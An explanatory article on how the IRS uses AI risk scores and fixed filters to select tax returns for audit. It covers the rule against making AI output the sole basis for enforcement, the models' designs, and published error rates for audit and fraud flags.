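# AI risk flags in tax audits and the rule that no AI output may be the sole basis for enforcement

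## What happens between a tax return and a penalty?

Tax authorities use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly statistical and machine-learning models, to help them choose which tax returns to audit. A model typically gives each return a risk score, which ranks it by how likely it is to contain an error or how large that error may be. A return that scores high or triggers a fixed rule gets a risk flag, which marks it for closer examination. Several laws and internal policies limit what an authority may then do. Their central rule is that an AI output may not be the only ground for an enforcement step against a taxpayer. The wording differs between authorities, so "the sole-basis rule" is best read as a family of rules.

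The rule's effect depends on the stage at which a flag is used. A flag that leads to an audit takes up the taxpayer's time, and the taxpayer may have to pay an accountant, but it does not change the tax bill. If a flag set the bill, it would create a debt that the state could collect from wages and bank accounts. Tax law requires a series of decisions between opening an audit and setting the bill, and different officials make them on different evidence.

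The US federal income tax, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) administers, is a good example of the steps between a return and a penalty. Other countries have their own versions. In India, the Income Tax Department uses a computer-aided scheme to select returns for scrutiny, and an officer must send the taxpayer a notice before making an assessment based on the findings.

### Why the IRS has to choose

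Americans work out their own tax and report it on a return. If they report too little, the IRS often cannot tell until someone examines the return. According to the tax blog Taxgirl (2026), underreporting makes up about 77% of the US tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. Underpayment accounts for about 14%.

The IRS has far too few staff to examine every return. In fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, it processed 271.4 million tax returns and other forms, according to its *SOI Tax Stats*, and closed 497,621 audits, or roughly one for every 545 forms. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the audits mostly concern returns from earlier years and the larger figure includes forms that are not returns. Audit rates rise steeply with income. For tax year 2021, the latest year for which the ordinary time limit on audits has run out, *Compliance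 presence*, a chapter of the IRS's annual Data Book, puts the rate at 6.6% for people reporting income of $10 million or more, 3.9% for those between $5 million and $10 million, and 0.9% for those between $1 million and $5 million.

The IRS has since lost capacity. It had 27,217 examination and collection employees in fiscal year 2024 and 17,517 by January 2026, and new audits of individual returns fell by 30% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025*. Better models do not make up for lost staff on their own. The fullest public account of the IRS's AI tools is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. One official told GAO that the IRS might no longer deploy a model for prioritising returns because the programme might have no staff left to conduct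 the audits.

### Selection and examination

Imagine a self-employed decorator who claims far higher van costs than other decorators with similar income. The IRS checks her arithmetic before it pays any refund, and her return, like most, may go no further. The next stage is selection, when the agency chooses which returns to check, using several methods that include random sampling and computerised screening. Where AI does the screening, GAO reports that the model usually supplies a risk score or a recommendation, and an IRS official reviews it and decides whether to pursue an audit. The evidence is whatever the agency already holds, chiefly the return itself, her earlier returns, and reports from banks and customers. The decorator takes no part in selection, and the IRS does not tell her the score. She has no right to appeal against being chosen.

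In an examination, commonly called an audit, the tax agency checks the return. In a correspondence audit, an examiner asks by letter for proof of one or two items, and the taxpayer sends documents back. In a field audit, a revenue agent meets the taxpayer or a representative, often at the place of business, reads the books and can follow a question from one part of the return to another. A field agent may see within an hour that the decorator covers three counties and that her mileage is plausible, while a correspondence examiner sees only what she sends.

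Field audits are less common than audits by letter but involve larger sums. According to IRS figures, they produced $19.1 billion of the $26.8 billion in additional tax that examiners recommended in fiscal year 2025, and audits by letter produced the other $7.7 billion or so. Taxgirl reports that the field total was $24.1 billion two years earlier, and that it fell in 2025 while the total from audits by letter rose. A growing share of the additional tax the IRS proposes therefore comes from audits by letter, which give taxpayers less opportunity to explain themselves.

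US law generally expects taxpayers to prove the deductions they claim. If the decorator has no mileage log or receipts, the examiner can disallow the cost without showing that she invented it. If her records are in order, the examiner closes the case without changing the tax. This is called a no-change audit. Some audits end in a refund. If the examiner proposes more tax, the decorator can agree, send more evidence, or take the dispute to the IRS Independent Office of Appeals, whose officers did not conduct the audit.

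### Assessment, penalty and collection

The IRS assesses a tax by formally recording it as owed. If a taxpayer does not accept the result of an audit, the agency must send her a notice of deficiency before it assesses the tax, and she normally has 90 days to petition the US Tax Court without paying first. The judge decides on the evidence about the van, such as receipts, and ordinarily does not ask why the IRS picked her return, so whether the flag was well founded should not affect the result.

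Audits by letter are a weak point in this sequence. Suppose the decorator has moved house and never sees the letters. The examiner disallows the van costs, the 90 days run out, and the IRS assesses the tax. The stated ground is that she failed to prove an expense, but nobody has learned anything about her van since the model flagged it. An official could still truthfully say that no AI output was the sole basis for the debt.

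The IRS needs a separate legal ground to impose a penalty. The usual accuracy penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax, for negligence or a substantial understatement, and the taxpayer can avoid it by showing reasonable cause and good faith. The civil fraud penalty is 75%, and the IRS must prove the fraud by clear and convincing evidence. A supervisor must approve most penalties in writing, but the statute exempts those that a computer calculates automatically, an exception Congress wrote long before today's AI models.

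If she does not pay on demand, the IRS begins collection. It can place a lien on her property, which is a legal claim against it, or levy her wages and bank account, which means taking the money. Before a first levy she usually has 30 days to request a hearing, and she can ask to pay by instalments. At the hearing she can generally dispute the tax itself only if she had no earlier chance to do so, so disputes after the assessment are mostly about payment rather than the facts.

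Examinations brought in $6.5 billion of revenue in fiscal year 2025, compared with the $26.8 billion that examiners recommended, according to CFO Brew. The two sums partly concern different audits because cases take years to finish, and some of the difference is tax that people owe but cannot pay. Even so, an examiner's proposal is far from an established debt.

Prosecution is rare. The IRS reports that its Criminal Investigation unit completed 2,850 investigations in fiscal year 2025. Of these, 1,085 concerned tax crimes involving lawfully earned income, and the rest dealt with matters such as money laundering and narcotics. The unit can recommend charges, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring them. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and for most tax offences that includes proof that the person broke the law wilfully. The decorator's unusual van costs might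 prompt an investigation, but they would fall far short of the proof needed for a conviction.

The IRS can assess tax without an audit. Its Automated Underreporter Program compares returns with the forms that employers, banks and other third parties file, and the IRS then contacts the taxpayer about any mismatch. Another programme, Automated Substitute for Return, prepares returns for some people who didn't file and assesses tax, interest and penalties based on those returns. The two programmes closed about 1.58 million cases in fiscal year 2025, more than three times the number of audits.

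Computers do much of this work too, but the extra tax is based on a document about the particular taxpayer, such as a bank's statement of the interest it paid her. This is independent evidence, meaning facts about the case that do not come from a model's output. The bank may have made a mistake, but she can see the figure and dispute it. A risk score indicates that her return resembles others that contained errors, which she cannot dispute in the same way.

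### Flagging, preparing and drafting

AI can enter this sequence in three different ways, and the sole-basis rule bears on each of them differently.

Flagging returns is the oldest and most direct use of AI in this process. The IRS began AI projects for classifying returns and selecting issues to audit in 2017, according to ExecutiveGov (2026), a trade publication reporting on work by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the agency's internal watchdog. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* describes a current tool that weighs the outputs of several machine-learning models to flag possible fraud, after which a person reviews the result. In its AI governance policy, the IRS (2026) presumes that any AI that influences whether a taxpayer is audited, or which parts of a return the audit covers, is "high-impact" and therefore needs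 extra testing and oversight. Such a flag can easily comply with the sole-basis rule because opening an audit does not impose a penalty, but a problem arises later if the people who handle the case add nothing to the flag.

AI can also help to prepare a case. GAO found that the Criminal Investigation unit has contracted for tools that gather information online to build criminal cases. *IRS to Implement New AI Programs in Review Processes*, a note by the law firm Roetzel & Andress, says that AI agents that review and analyse taxpayers' documents are being given to staff in the Office of Chief Counsel, the Office of Appeals and the Taxpayer Advocate, which helps people in dispute with the IRS. These tools handle the evidence that is supposed to test a flag. If one model flags the decorator's return and another misreads her receipts, the file appears to contain two grounds for disallowing the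 cost, both produced by AI. Whether a rule against relying solely on "an AI output" covers that case depends on its wording.

A language model could also draft the decision itself, whether that is a notice, a penalty letter or a ruling on an appeal. The IRS policy tells staff not to use generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, for binding determinations on taxpayer rights "without proper oversight". This allows such use with oversight, so the rule's effect depends on what the overseer does. Roetzel & Andress report that the new agents leave final decisions to people.

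### How much AI the IRS uses

The IRS keeps an inventory of its AI use cases, which are specific applications of AI to business needs. According to GAO, the IRS reported 10 use cases in August 2022 and had 126 active ones in June 2025, 61% of which were still in development. The inventory had reached 225 by December 2025, according to a TIGTA count reported by ExecutiveGov.

The number of use cases did grow, but the inventory overstates the early growth. Of the 126 use cases, the IRS had started 84 in the three years to June 2025. The other 42 were older, and many of them were not listed in 2022. By that count, the number roughly tripled by mid-2025, while the inventory suggests a twelvefold rise. The definitions also changed, as federal guidance required agencies to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 and dropped the requirement in 2024.

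Most of the entries are for purposes other than choosing whom to audit. In June 2025 the inventory listed 59 tools for internal efficiency, such as rewriting old computer code, and 24 for taxpayer services, many of them chatbots and telephone voice bots. Another 43 were for tax compliance and fraud detection, and only 18 of those were in operation. Tools in the compliance and fraud category do most of the flagging, although the IRS lists a few similar tools under efficiency.

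The inventory also omitted the criminal-case tools when GAO reviewed it, partly because the officials responsible did not realise that the reporting rules covered contracted software. They planned to add seven entries. The public sees even less because agencies may leave sensitive uses and some research projects out of the published version. FedScoop reported that the Treasury inventory published in January 2026 listed 61 use cases for the IRS. That is a little over a quarter of the number TIGTA gave for the month before.

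## How does a model choose which returns to flag?

A tax authority knows the correct tax for very few of the returns it receives, so it has to estimate from the return and other records which ones an audit would change. The IRS uses several methods that draw on different information and are prone to different errors.

### Fixed rules and matching

The simplest selection system is a list of human-written rules. Each rule takes facts from the return or from an outside file and gives a yes or no. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) describes one such system, the Dependent Database, which the IRS uses for refundable credits, the credits that the government pays out even when they exceed the tax due. Some rules check for problems within the returns, such as two taxpayers using the same identification number. Others compare the children on a return with two outside databases, one of child support and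 custody orders and one that links parents to newborn children. If a database contradicts the return, the system flags the return.

Most of the errors come from the files. The custody records change only when parents report a change, so a father whose daughter moved in with him last spring may appear to be making a false claim. The birth records list only parents, so they cannot confirm that a grandmother is raising her grandson. Matching also misses anything no third party has reported, such as cash a customer paid a decorator.

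In 2011 the IRS evaluated the custody database and found it too unreliable to support the use of "math error" authority, which lets the agency assess tax without first sending a notice of deficiency. Officials told GAO that the data were still a strong indicator of risk, and the IRS kept using them to choose returns to audit, but not as a substitute for an audit.

### The discriminant function

The IRS has scored returns since 1969 with a formula called the discriminant function, or DIF, which turns entries on the return into one number. According to the IRS's *Section 12. Examination/EP-EO/Appeals*, the formula gives a weight to each of certain basic characteristics and adds the weights. A higher score means a higher probability of a significant change in tax. The weights are secret, but an invented version might add 40 points for high van costs and 25 for a second year of losses, and subtract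 10 for wages that an employer has confirmed. A decorator with all three would score 55. The IRS sets the weights by comparing returns that needed a significant change in past random audits with returns that did not.

A sum of this kind handles combinations badly. High van costs are plausible for a decorator who works across three counties and odd for one who works on a single street, but the sum adds the same 40 points to both. The score also depends on the kinds of error that earlier audits found. Because hidden income is hard to detect, the IRS built a separate formula to find it, first using 1974 returns. New audits to test its unreported-income formulas would have taken several years, so the agency did a quick check by having eleven experts judge 400 returns (IRS, *Testing The UI-DIF Formulas*, 2002).

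DIF remains in use and accounted for about 29% of the field audits that the small-business division closed in fiscal year 2023, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). A much cruder test, based on the size of a return's losses, can sometimes select more productive audits. In a separate report, TIGTA looked at 1,142 audited returns with combined losses of at least $100,000. The audits produced an average assessment of $53,183, which was higher than the average for seven of the division's ten field audit strategies. The division had also found in its own projects that such returns were more productive to audit than those DIF selected.

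### Models trained on past audits

DIF is an early case of supervised learning, in which a program fits a model to the entries on past returns and their known audit results, called labels. The model then predicts either the probability that an audit of a new return will change the tax or the likely amount of the change. Newer models can use combinations of entries that a sum misses. For example, a decision tree might split traders by van costs and then split the high-cost group by the number of places they work. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees.

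From 2009 to 2024 the IRS used a supervised model to rank the returns that the Dependent Database had flagged. The model contained 44 rules, drawn from past audits, that predicted that an audit would lead to a change, and each rule had a confidence value. GAO found a flaw in how the model combined these values. A return could trigger every rule that another return did, plus others, and still get a lower score. Averaging the values would have this effect. For example, a return that triggers one rule with a confidence of 0.9 would score 0.9, while one that also triggers a rule with a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.7.

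Supervised models also reproduce mistakes in their labels. If the IRS audits a return before paying the refund and the taxpayer does not answer its letters, it withholds the refund and records the result as a "change". Between fiscal years 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of audits from the Dependent Database closed because the taxpayer did not respond. IRS officials acknowledge that some of those people were probably entitled to the money. A model trained on such records will partly predict who fails to answer letters, and flagging those people's returns will raise its apparent success rate.

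The IRS introduced a new scoring model in 2024. In the pilot, it had a lower no-change rate than its predecessor, but a high share of the audits it selected ended because the taxpayer did not reply or sent too little proof. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from finding more errors.

### Unusual returns

Anomaly detection uses the returns filed for the current year and does not need audit results. The model calculates an expected amount for each line from the relationships between the lines on those returns. It then gives the line a score that rises with the gap between the expected and reported amounts. If decorators with similar takings and material costs usually claim about $6,000 for a van, a claim of $14,000 produces a gap of $8,000 and a high score for that line.

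The IRS uses this method for individual returns that DIF has already selected. The model picks the three lines with the highest risk and sends them to the examiner as suggestions, which the examiner can drop or add to. Staff used to choose the issues by hand, and managers told TIGTA that different employees reached different results on the same returns. A similar model, the Line Anomaly Recommender, scores the returns of companies with assets of $10 million to $250 million, both line by line and as a whole. Staff review its output without seeing the scores.

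An unusual entry may be correct. A decorator may have bought a new van or taken on a distant contract. The method can also miss common errors. If most decorators claim private mileage as a business cost, the expected amount includes the overclaim, so a typical false claim matches it.

### Links between taxpayers

Network analysis scores a firm or a group of firms using records of who owns, pays or invoices whom, as well as individual returns. It suits value added tax, under which a seller charges tax and a business customer reclaims it using the seller's invoice. A fraudulent seller can collect the tax and disappear without paying it to the state. Each customer's return may look normal, but a map of the invoices can show that several customers bought from the same vanished firm or that the goods went round in a circle.

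The typical error is to flag an honest customer of the vanished firm, because it has the same links as an accomplice and the map alone is not enough to distinguish the two. A wrong tax number on an invoice can also create a false link or hide a real one.

Large partnerships in the United States pose a comparable problem. Many consist of several tiers of connected partnerships with thousands of partners, and TIGTA reports that the IRS has trouble following transactions through the tiers to the person who ultimately owes the tax. The machine-learning part of the IRS's large-partnership model is a form of anomaly detection. It examines each return and all its supporting forms for outliers, such as expenses that are high compared with those of other partnerships.

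### From a score to a flag

Most of these methods rank returns, and the number flagged depends on the agency's capacity. For refundable credits, the IRS first uses a planning model to set the number of audits for each month. Staff can set the model to favour more revenue, fewer no-change audits, faster cases or more replies from taxpayers, within the available staff hours. In recent years they have favoured revenue. The selection system then ranks the returns that broke a rule and selects them from the top until it reaches the planned number. GAO describes this last step as automatic.

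Suppose an agency has 4,000 staff hours and each audit takes four. It can audit 1,000 returns, so the score of the 1,000th-ranked return becomes the threshold for a flag. If the decorator's return ranks 700th, it is flagged. If the agency loses half its staff, it can audit only 500 returns and hers is not flagged, although nothing on it has changed. A flag shows that her return ranks high enough for the agency to audit, which does not mean it is more likely than not to contain an error.

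People have more say in field audits. Under instructions from the IRS (2023), planning staff work out how many DIF returns they need, order them and "survey" some, meaning they set them aside without an audit. Other tools act before anyone has looked at the case. GAO found one that pauses a refund when a return may involve identity theft, and an employee reviews the case afterwards. It found another that determines whether taxpayers get relief when their accounts already carry an identity-theft flag.

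### Likely errors and large errors

The ranking depends on what the model predicts. Suppose return A has a 90% chance of containing a $500 error, and return B has a 20% chance of containing a $50,000 error. The expected error is the chance multiplied by the size, which is $450 for A and $10,000 for B. A model that predicts the probability of an error ranks A first, while one that predicts the expected amount ranks B first. If the agency can audit only one of them, the choice of what to predict determines which taxpayer is audited.

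A hundred returns like A would contain about 90 errors worth $45,000 in total. A hundred like B would contain about 20 errors worth $1 million in total, and the other 80 taxpayers would be audited even though their returns were correct. An agency that wants a low no-change rate should therefore prefer A, while one that wants revenue should prefer B. The choice of target also affects how audits are distributed across income and racial groups.

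Accounting for staff time nearly closes the gap between A and B. If an examiner can check A by letter in two hours and B needs a 40-hour field audit, the expected yield is $225 an hour for A and $250 for B. The expected amount also poorly describes any one taxpayer's position. The person who filed return B owes either nothing more or $50,000, not the expected $10,000.

The IRS has piloted a model that would select individual returns by adding up the anomalies on each one. According to TIGTA, the pilot showed that the model would bring in more tax per hour of examination but also produce more no-change audits. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy it. The model could also conflict with a former Treasury secretary's directive not to raise audit rates for households with incomes below $400,000.

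### The returns nobody audited

An agency has audit results, which serve as labels, only for the returns it audited, and it did not choose those returns at random. This is known as the selective-label problem.

If an agency has audited 1,000 traders for high van costs and found errors in 400 of their returns, a model trained on its files will estimate a 40% error rate for high van costs. If the agency has never audited traders for reporting low takings, the model will have no basis for estimating their error rate, even if half of them hide cash income. If the agency keeps choosing audits this way, next year's will again go to traders with high van costs. The results will make the model appear better supported, but the hidden cash will remain undetected.

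The problem also affects tests of new models. An agency can test whether a new model would have picked the old returns that turned out to be wrong, but only among returns that its old methods chose. If the new model picks other returns, the agency cannot tell from its old files whether those picks are right. The IRS faces this obstacle because its 2024 model for refundable credits picked largely different returns from its predecessor in the pilot.

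Random audits give models labels for taxpayers whom no existing method would have chosen. The IRS runs these audits through its National Research Program. It groups returns by characteristics such as income, self-employment and credits, then draws returns at random from each group. Because it knows each return's chance of selection, it can weight the results to represent all taxpayers. If it audits one return in 10,000 from a group, each result stands for 10,000 returns. DIF's formulas are based on the results, as the IRS (2006) told its staff.

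These audits are expensive and intrusive because examiners go through nearly every line. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the programme audited about 14,000 returns a year from 2006 to 2014. Roughly half of the audits ended without a change.

Examiners also miss errors. The IRS applies a statistical adjustment for errors that its random audits did not detect, and GAO reports that this raises the estimate of tax lost each year to individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. Almost half of the estimated loss therefore comes from errors that no examiner found, so even random audits cannot provide correct labels for training a model to detect them.

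### Finding tax and measuring it together

The IRS has traditionally kept random audits, which measure non-compliance, apart from targeted audits, which collect tax. Henderson and colleagues, a team that included IRS staff, tested whether one set of audits could do both. They simulated audit selection using the 2006–2014 random audits, whose results were already known. Each year a program could choose 600 returns from about 11,000, using 500 pieces of information about each. It received the results after a delay, retrained its model and chose again. The team ran the simulation 20 times on different subsets of the data.

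Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works in the following steps:

1. A random forest predicts the tax adjustment for every return.
2. The program takes the returns with the highest predictions. In the two best settings, these filled 80% of the budget, or 480 places.
3. It sorts the remaining returns into bins with similar predicted risk.
4. It fills the other 120 places by drawing a bin, with riskier bins more likely to come up, and then a return at random from within it.
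5. It weights each randomly drawn result by the inverse of its chance of selection to estimate the average error among all taxpayers.

A return's chance of selection in the fourth step is p = mπ/N, where m is the number of random places, π is the chance of drawing its bin and N is the number of returns in that bin. With 120 places, a 10% chance of drawing the bin and 600 returns in it, p is 0.02. Each return drawn from the bin then counts as 50 returns. This makes the estimate unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions. Another setting gives every bin a minimum chance of being drawn, so that no group of taxpayers escapes audits altogether.

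The table shows results for five approaches. "Bias" is how far off the estimate of average error was on average, and "spread" is how much it varied between runs, both as percentages of the true value. An audit counted as no-change if it found less than $200.

| Approach | Tax found, 2006–2014 | Bias | Spread | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
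| 10% random, the rest highest predictions | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for steadier estimates | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random only | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random selection. Its total was close to that from auditing the returns with the highest predictions, with overlapping confidence intervals. It removed nearly all of the bias but made the estimate much less stable. On a measure that combines bias and spread, where lower is better, the revenue setting scored 34.2, compared with 21.5 for taking the highest predictions and 10.5 for the mixture with 10% random audits. The new method is therefore worth using only if an unbiased estimate is needed. Henderson and colleagues argue that public agencies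 do need one, citing federal guidance calling for statistically valid estimates of improper payments.

The random forest also found significantly more tax than a simplified stand-in for DIF. The comparison is not quite even, because the stand-in predicted whether an error would exceed $200, while the forest predicted the error's size. But in a separate test, forests also ranked returns better than simple linear models that predicted the same target.

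The simulation is easier than the real task because the program audited about one return in 19, a far higher share than the IRS can audit, and every label came from a thorough audit. Ordinary audits look at only a few issues, so they may not record errors elsewhere on the return.

The IRS was moving its random audits in a similar direction. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) describes how the IRS chose 4,000 returns for tax year 2019 in the traditional way and 4,000 with the help of AI. The AI models scored each return for its risk of error and the likely change in tax. The IRS then drew 1,500 returns at random from groups it had formed to detect new kinds of error, and chose another 2,500 that were more likely to produce a large change in tax. It dropped the traditional sample after that year, before it had the full results of the comparison.

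The new samples are much smaller. The programme used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes to lower-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller samples will make the overall estimate of unpaid tax less certain, and that they were looking for ways to add data from ordinary audits. GAO found that the IRS had set no targets for the new process and had no plan to evaluate it. The IRS also uses these audits to update its selection models, so a weak sample could affect later flags.

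### How the newer models have performed

In a 2025 review of the individual, corporate and large-partnership models, TIGTA concluded that the IRS could not readily show whether they had improved its audits. The best evidence is for the model that suggests issues on individual returns, which the IRS tested against manual selection in a controlled pilot before adopting it. The agency expects this model to bring in about $26 million a year in extra assessments by freeing 14 employees to audit returns instead of screening them. That estimate does not show that the model picks better issues.

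The IRS has used the corporate model since March 2021, mainly to find cases on which new examiners can train. It replaced an older scoring system. In fiscal years 2015 to 2018, nearly 50% of audits under that older system closed with no change. Tests on past audits suggested the new model would find more non-compliant returns, but the IRS ran no randomised trial. Four years after launch, the division had no separate figures for the audits the model had selected.

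For tax year 2021, the IRS identified 1,617 potential large partnerships. By April 2024, it had chosen to audit 82 returns that the model rated as high risk, with average assets of more than $10 billion. None of those audits had closed when TIGTA reported, so nobody knew how many flags were right. The IRS had tested the model but had not piloted it. It has since begun reviewing a sample of partnerships that the model rated as having no risk, which could reveal errors that auditing only high-risk returns would miss.

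The IRS does not routinely feed examination results back into these models, partly because of timing. For tax year 2021, the first audits of individual returns began in October 2022 and the last run of the model was in February 2023, so few results could arrive in time. Corporate audits take more than a year on average. TIGTA argued that the IRS could still use the results for later years. Examiners already record each adjustment by issue, so the agency could remove issues that rarely lead to adjustments from the model's suggestions and add ones that examiners keep finding on their own.

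In *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation* (2019), TIGTA wanted the IRS to use examination results to improve DIF. The IRS replied that random audits already supported its formulas and that the examination results offered nothing it could act on. The selective-label problem gives the IRS some reason for caution, because ordinary audits reflect earlier choices about which returns to examine. But Henderson and colleagues found that a random forest model trained only on randomly chosen returns brought in between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less over the simulation than one also trained on targeted audits. They recommended adding ordinary audits to the training data and carefully correcting for the imbalance, which requires a large enough random sample.

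The IRS accepted TIGTA's recommendation in 2025, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. Its research office, which helped build several of the models, lost 63 employees who worked on AI between January and May that year, about a tenth of its staff. By December 2025 the IRS had carried out two of the 16 recommendations in GAO's three earlier reports on random audits, refundable credits and large partnerships.

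## How often are the flags wrong?

Published error rates for tax flags range from about 1% to more than 80%. Much of that range comes from differences in what counts as an error and which returns are included in the denominator.

### Precision, false positives and the base rate

Precision is the share of flagged returns that contain an error of the kind the model was meant to find. A flagged return with no such error is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of all returns without the error that the model flags anyway. The base rate is the share of all returns that contain the error. The catch rate, which statisticians call recall or sensitivity, is the share of faulty returns that the model flags.

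If b is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false positive rate, then:

precision = cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

The top line is the share of all returns that the model flags correctly. The bottom line adds the share that it flags wrongly.

Suppose a tax authority receives 1,000,000 returns, of which 20,000 contain a serious error (a base rate of 2%). Its model flags 70% of the faulty returns and 3% of the sound ones (the false positive rate). Because sound returns outnumber faulty ones by 49 to one, this produces 14,000 true flags and 29,400 false ones. The model's precision is therefore 32%, which means that about two in three flagged returns contain no serious error.

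The authority can raise the score a return needs to be flagged. Suppose the model then catches only 30% of the faulty returns and wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 14,000 | 6,000 |
| False flags | 29,400 | 1,960 |
| Precision | 32% | 75% |
| Serious errors missed | 6,000 | 14,000 |

The stricter threshold removes more than nine in ten of the false flags, but a quarter of the flags it still raises are wrong, and it misses 14,000 serious errors. An authority might accept the looser threshold if its next step is a quick check against another database, and prefer the stricter one if each flag leads to a 40-hour field audit.

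### Filters for identity theft and refund fraud

Identity theft flags are the easiest to check, because either the taxpayer filed the return or a thief did. The IRS screens returns for identity theft before paying refunds and had 76 filters to detect it in the 2025 filing season, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026). When a filter selects a return, the IRS first tries to confirm from its own data that the return is genuine. If it cannot, it writes to the taxpayer and asks for proof of identity.

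The IRS calls the share of these flags that fall on legitimate returns the "false detection rate", which is one minus precision. It has used "false positive rate" for the same share when describing its filters against other kinds of refund fraud. This differs from the standard definition given above, and a reader who confuses the two could mistake a very bad filter for a fairly good one, or the reverse.

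From 2018 to 2022, an average of 59% of the returns that the identity-theft filters selected were legitimate, with annual figures between 47% and 63%. The share was 55% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. The 2.4 million legitimate returns selected in 2024 were 1.4% of the 163.5 million returns filed that year. The filters selected about 3% of all returns, and most of those were legitimate, as the base-rate calculation predicts when thefts are rare.

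Of the other 48%, the IRS had confirmed identity theft in only 185,000 returns by late December 2024, or about 4% of the 4.4 million selected that year. It had neither cleared nor confirmed as theft some 1.8 million others, and some of those cases were still open. A thief has little reason to answer a letter asking for proof of identity, but an honest taxpayer who has moved may not answer it either. On these figures, the filters' precision could be anywhere from about 4% to just under half.

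TIGTA also reports that some IRS filters used to exclude returns with a certain characteristic, which the published text blacks out. In 2024 the IRS stopped excluding them because it had noticed more fraud among them. Selections of these returns rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. The number of legitimate returns selected therefore rose from about 17,000 to about 130,000, while the number of other returns rose from about 61,000 to about 130,000. About 62% of the extra flags fell on legitimate returns. The legitimate share could still change, as the IRS had not finished reviewing the cases.

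The filters for other refund fraud have been wrong more often. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent organisation within the IRS, reported that 81% of their flags were wrong between January and late October 2018. In the 2019 filing season the figure was 71%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Refund Delays Continue to Be Big Problem for IRS, Advocate Says* (2020). A new filter that season, "Filter X", stopped nearly 1.1 million returns, and the IRS eventually paid more than half of those refunds. These rates are old and may not describe the filters in use now.

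There is no agreed limit on the share of flags that can be wrong. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reviewed fraud detection in government and business and found that a rate of around 50% is generally accepted. Yet when the IRS set a goal of nearly 50% for its identity theft filters, the Service said the goal "lacks ambition". The IRS division responsible for the filters argues that proving one's identity is less of a burden than having a thief's return posted to one's account, which takes about 18 months to put right. That is a reasonable defence of a low-precision filter when a flag leads to an identity check, but it would be much weaker if the flag led to a penalty.

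The IRS suspended over 13 million returns for further review in the 2025 filing season, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025), and more than 14 million in 2026, according to the IRS's *Highlights a largely successful filing season and priorities for 2027*. These totals are not counts of fraud flags, since filters marked only about 2.1 million returns as possible identity theft in 2025.

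### The claim of 99% accuracy

Jim Clifford, the IRS official in charge of return integrity, has given a far more favourable figure. FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* reports his claim that the agency is "99% accurate" at stopping thieves who try to collect refunds in other people's names. He said all the estimates and studies supported this figure, but the article does not name any of the studies or explain how they calculated it.

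As worded, the claim gives the share of attempted fraud that the IRS stops, measured by either the number of attempts or their value. It does not count the honest taxpayers who were also stopped. An agency that froze every refund would stop 100% of the fraud. The IRS could therefore block 99% of attempted thefts even if more than half of its flags were on legitimate returns.

"Accurate" can also mean the share of all returns that a filter sorts correctly, but that measure is close to useless when the thing sought is rare. In 2024 the filters wrongly selected 2.4 million of 163.5 million returns, so they sorted at most 98.5% correctly, depending on how many thefts they missed. If the other 2 million returns they selected were all thefts, and there were no other thefts, a filter that never flagged anything would have been right about 98.8% of the time.

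A catch rate also requires an estimate of the fraud that got through. GAO's *Identity Theft and Tax Fraud* (2016) reports an IRS estimate that the agency prevented or recovered $22.5 billion in attempted identity-theft refund fraud in 2014 and paid out $3.1 billion. Those figures imply that it stopped about 88% by value. GAO cautioned that the true amounts could differ because undetected fraud is hard to measure. It also found that the IRS's figure for refunds protected included some returns more than once, because the agency counted a return each time it was caught. Such double counting makes the catch rate look higher than it is. The IRS may have improved greatly since 2014, but nobody can check the 99% figure without knowing how it accounts for undetected fraud and double counting.

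### What counts as an error on a tax return

An identity-theft flag is either right or wrong, even if the IRS never learns which. Most audit flags concern how much tax is owed, and it is harder to define what makes one of those flags wrong.

Many returns contain small errors, so an audit can change the tax even when the return has no serious error. If the decorator rounds up her mileage and underpays by $30, an audit will change her tax, although no model was built to find an error that small. In the example above, 29,400 of the 43,400 flagged returns had no serious error. Suppose half of those contained a trivial one. The authority would then close only 14,700 audits (34%) without a change, although 68% of the flagged returns had no serious error. Some changes also go in the taxpayer's favour. Those audits have found an error, though probably not one the model was meant to find.

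The law may be in dispute. TIGTA's *Trends in Compliance Activities Through Fiscal Year 2023* (2025) reports that between fiscal years 2020 and 2023, taxpayers disagreed with $47.7 billion, or 40%, of the $118.3 billion in changes that IRS examiners recommended. They appealed $9.8 billion from fiscal year 2020 alone. By September 2023 the Office of Appeals had assessed $1 billion of that, but many cases were still open, so the remaining $8.8 billion was not all examiner error. Whether a flag on such a return was right may depend on a settlement or court ruling years later.

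In fiscal year 2025, taxpayers disputed $12.6 billion of recommended tax, and $7.4 billion of that came from 55 audits of corporations with assets of at least $20 billion, according to the *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*. A company of that size may have disclosed every relevant fact and still disagree with the IRS about, for instance, the price at which one of its subsidiaries sold goods to another. In that case, a model that flagged the return would have found a real disagreement rather than a false statement.

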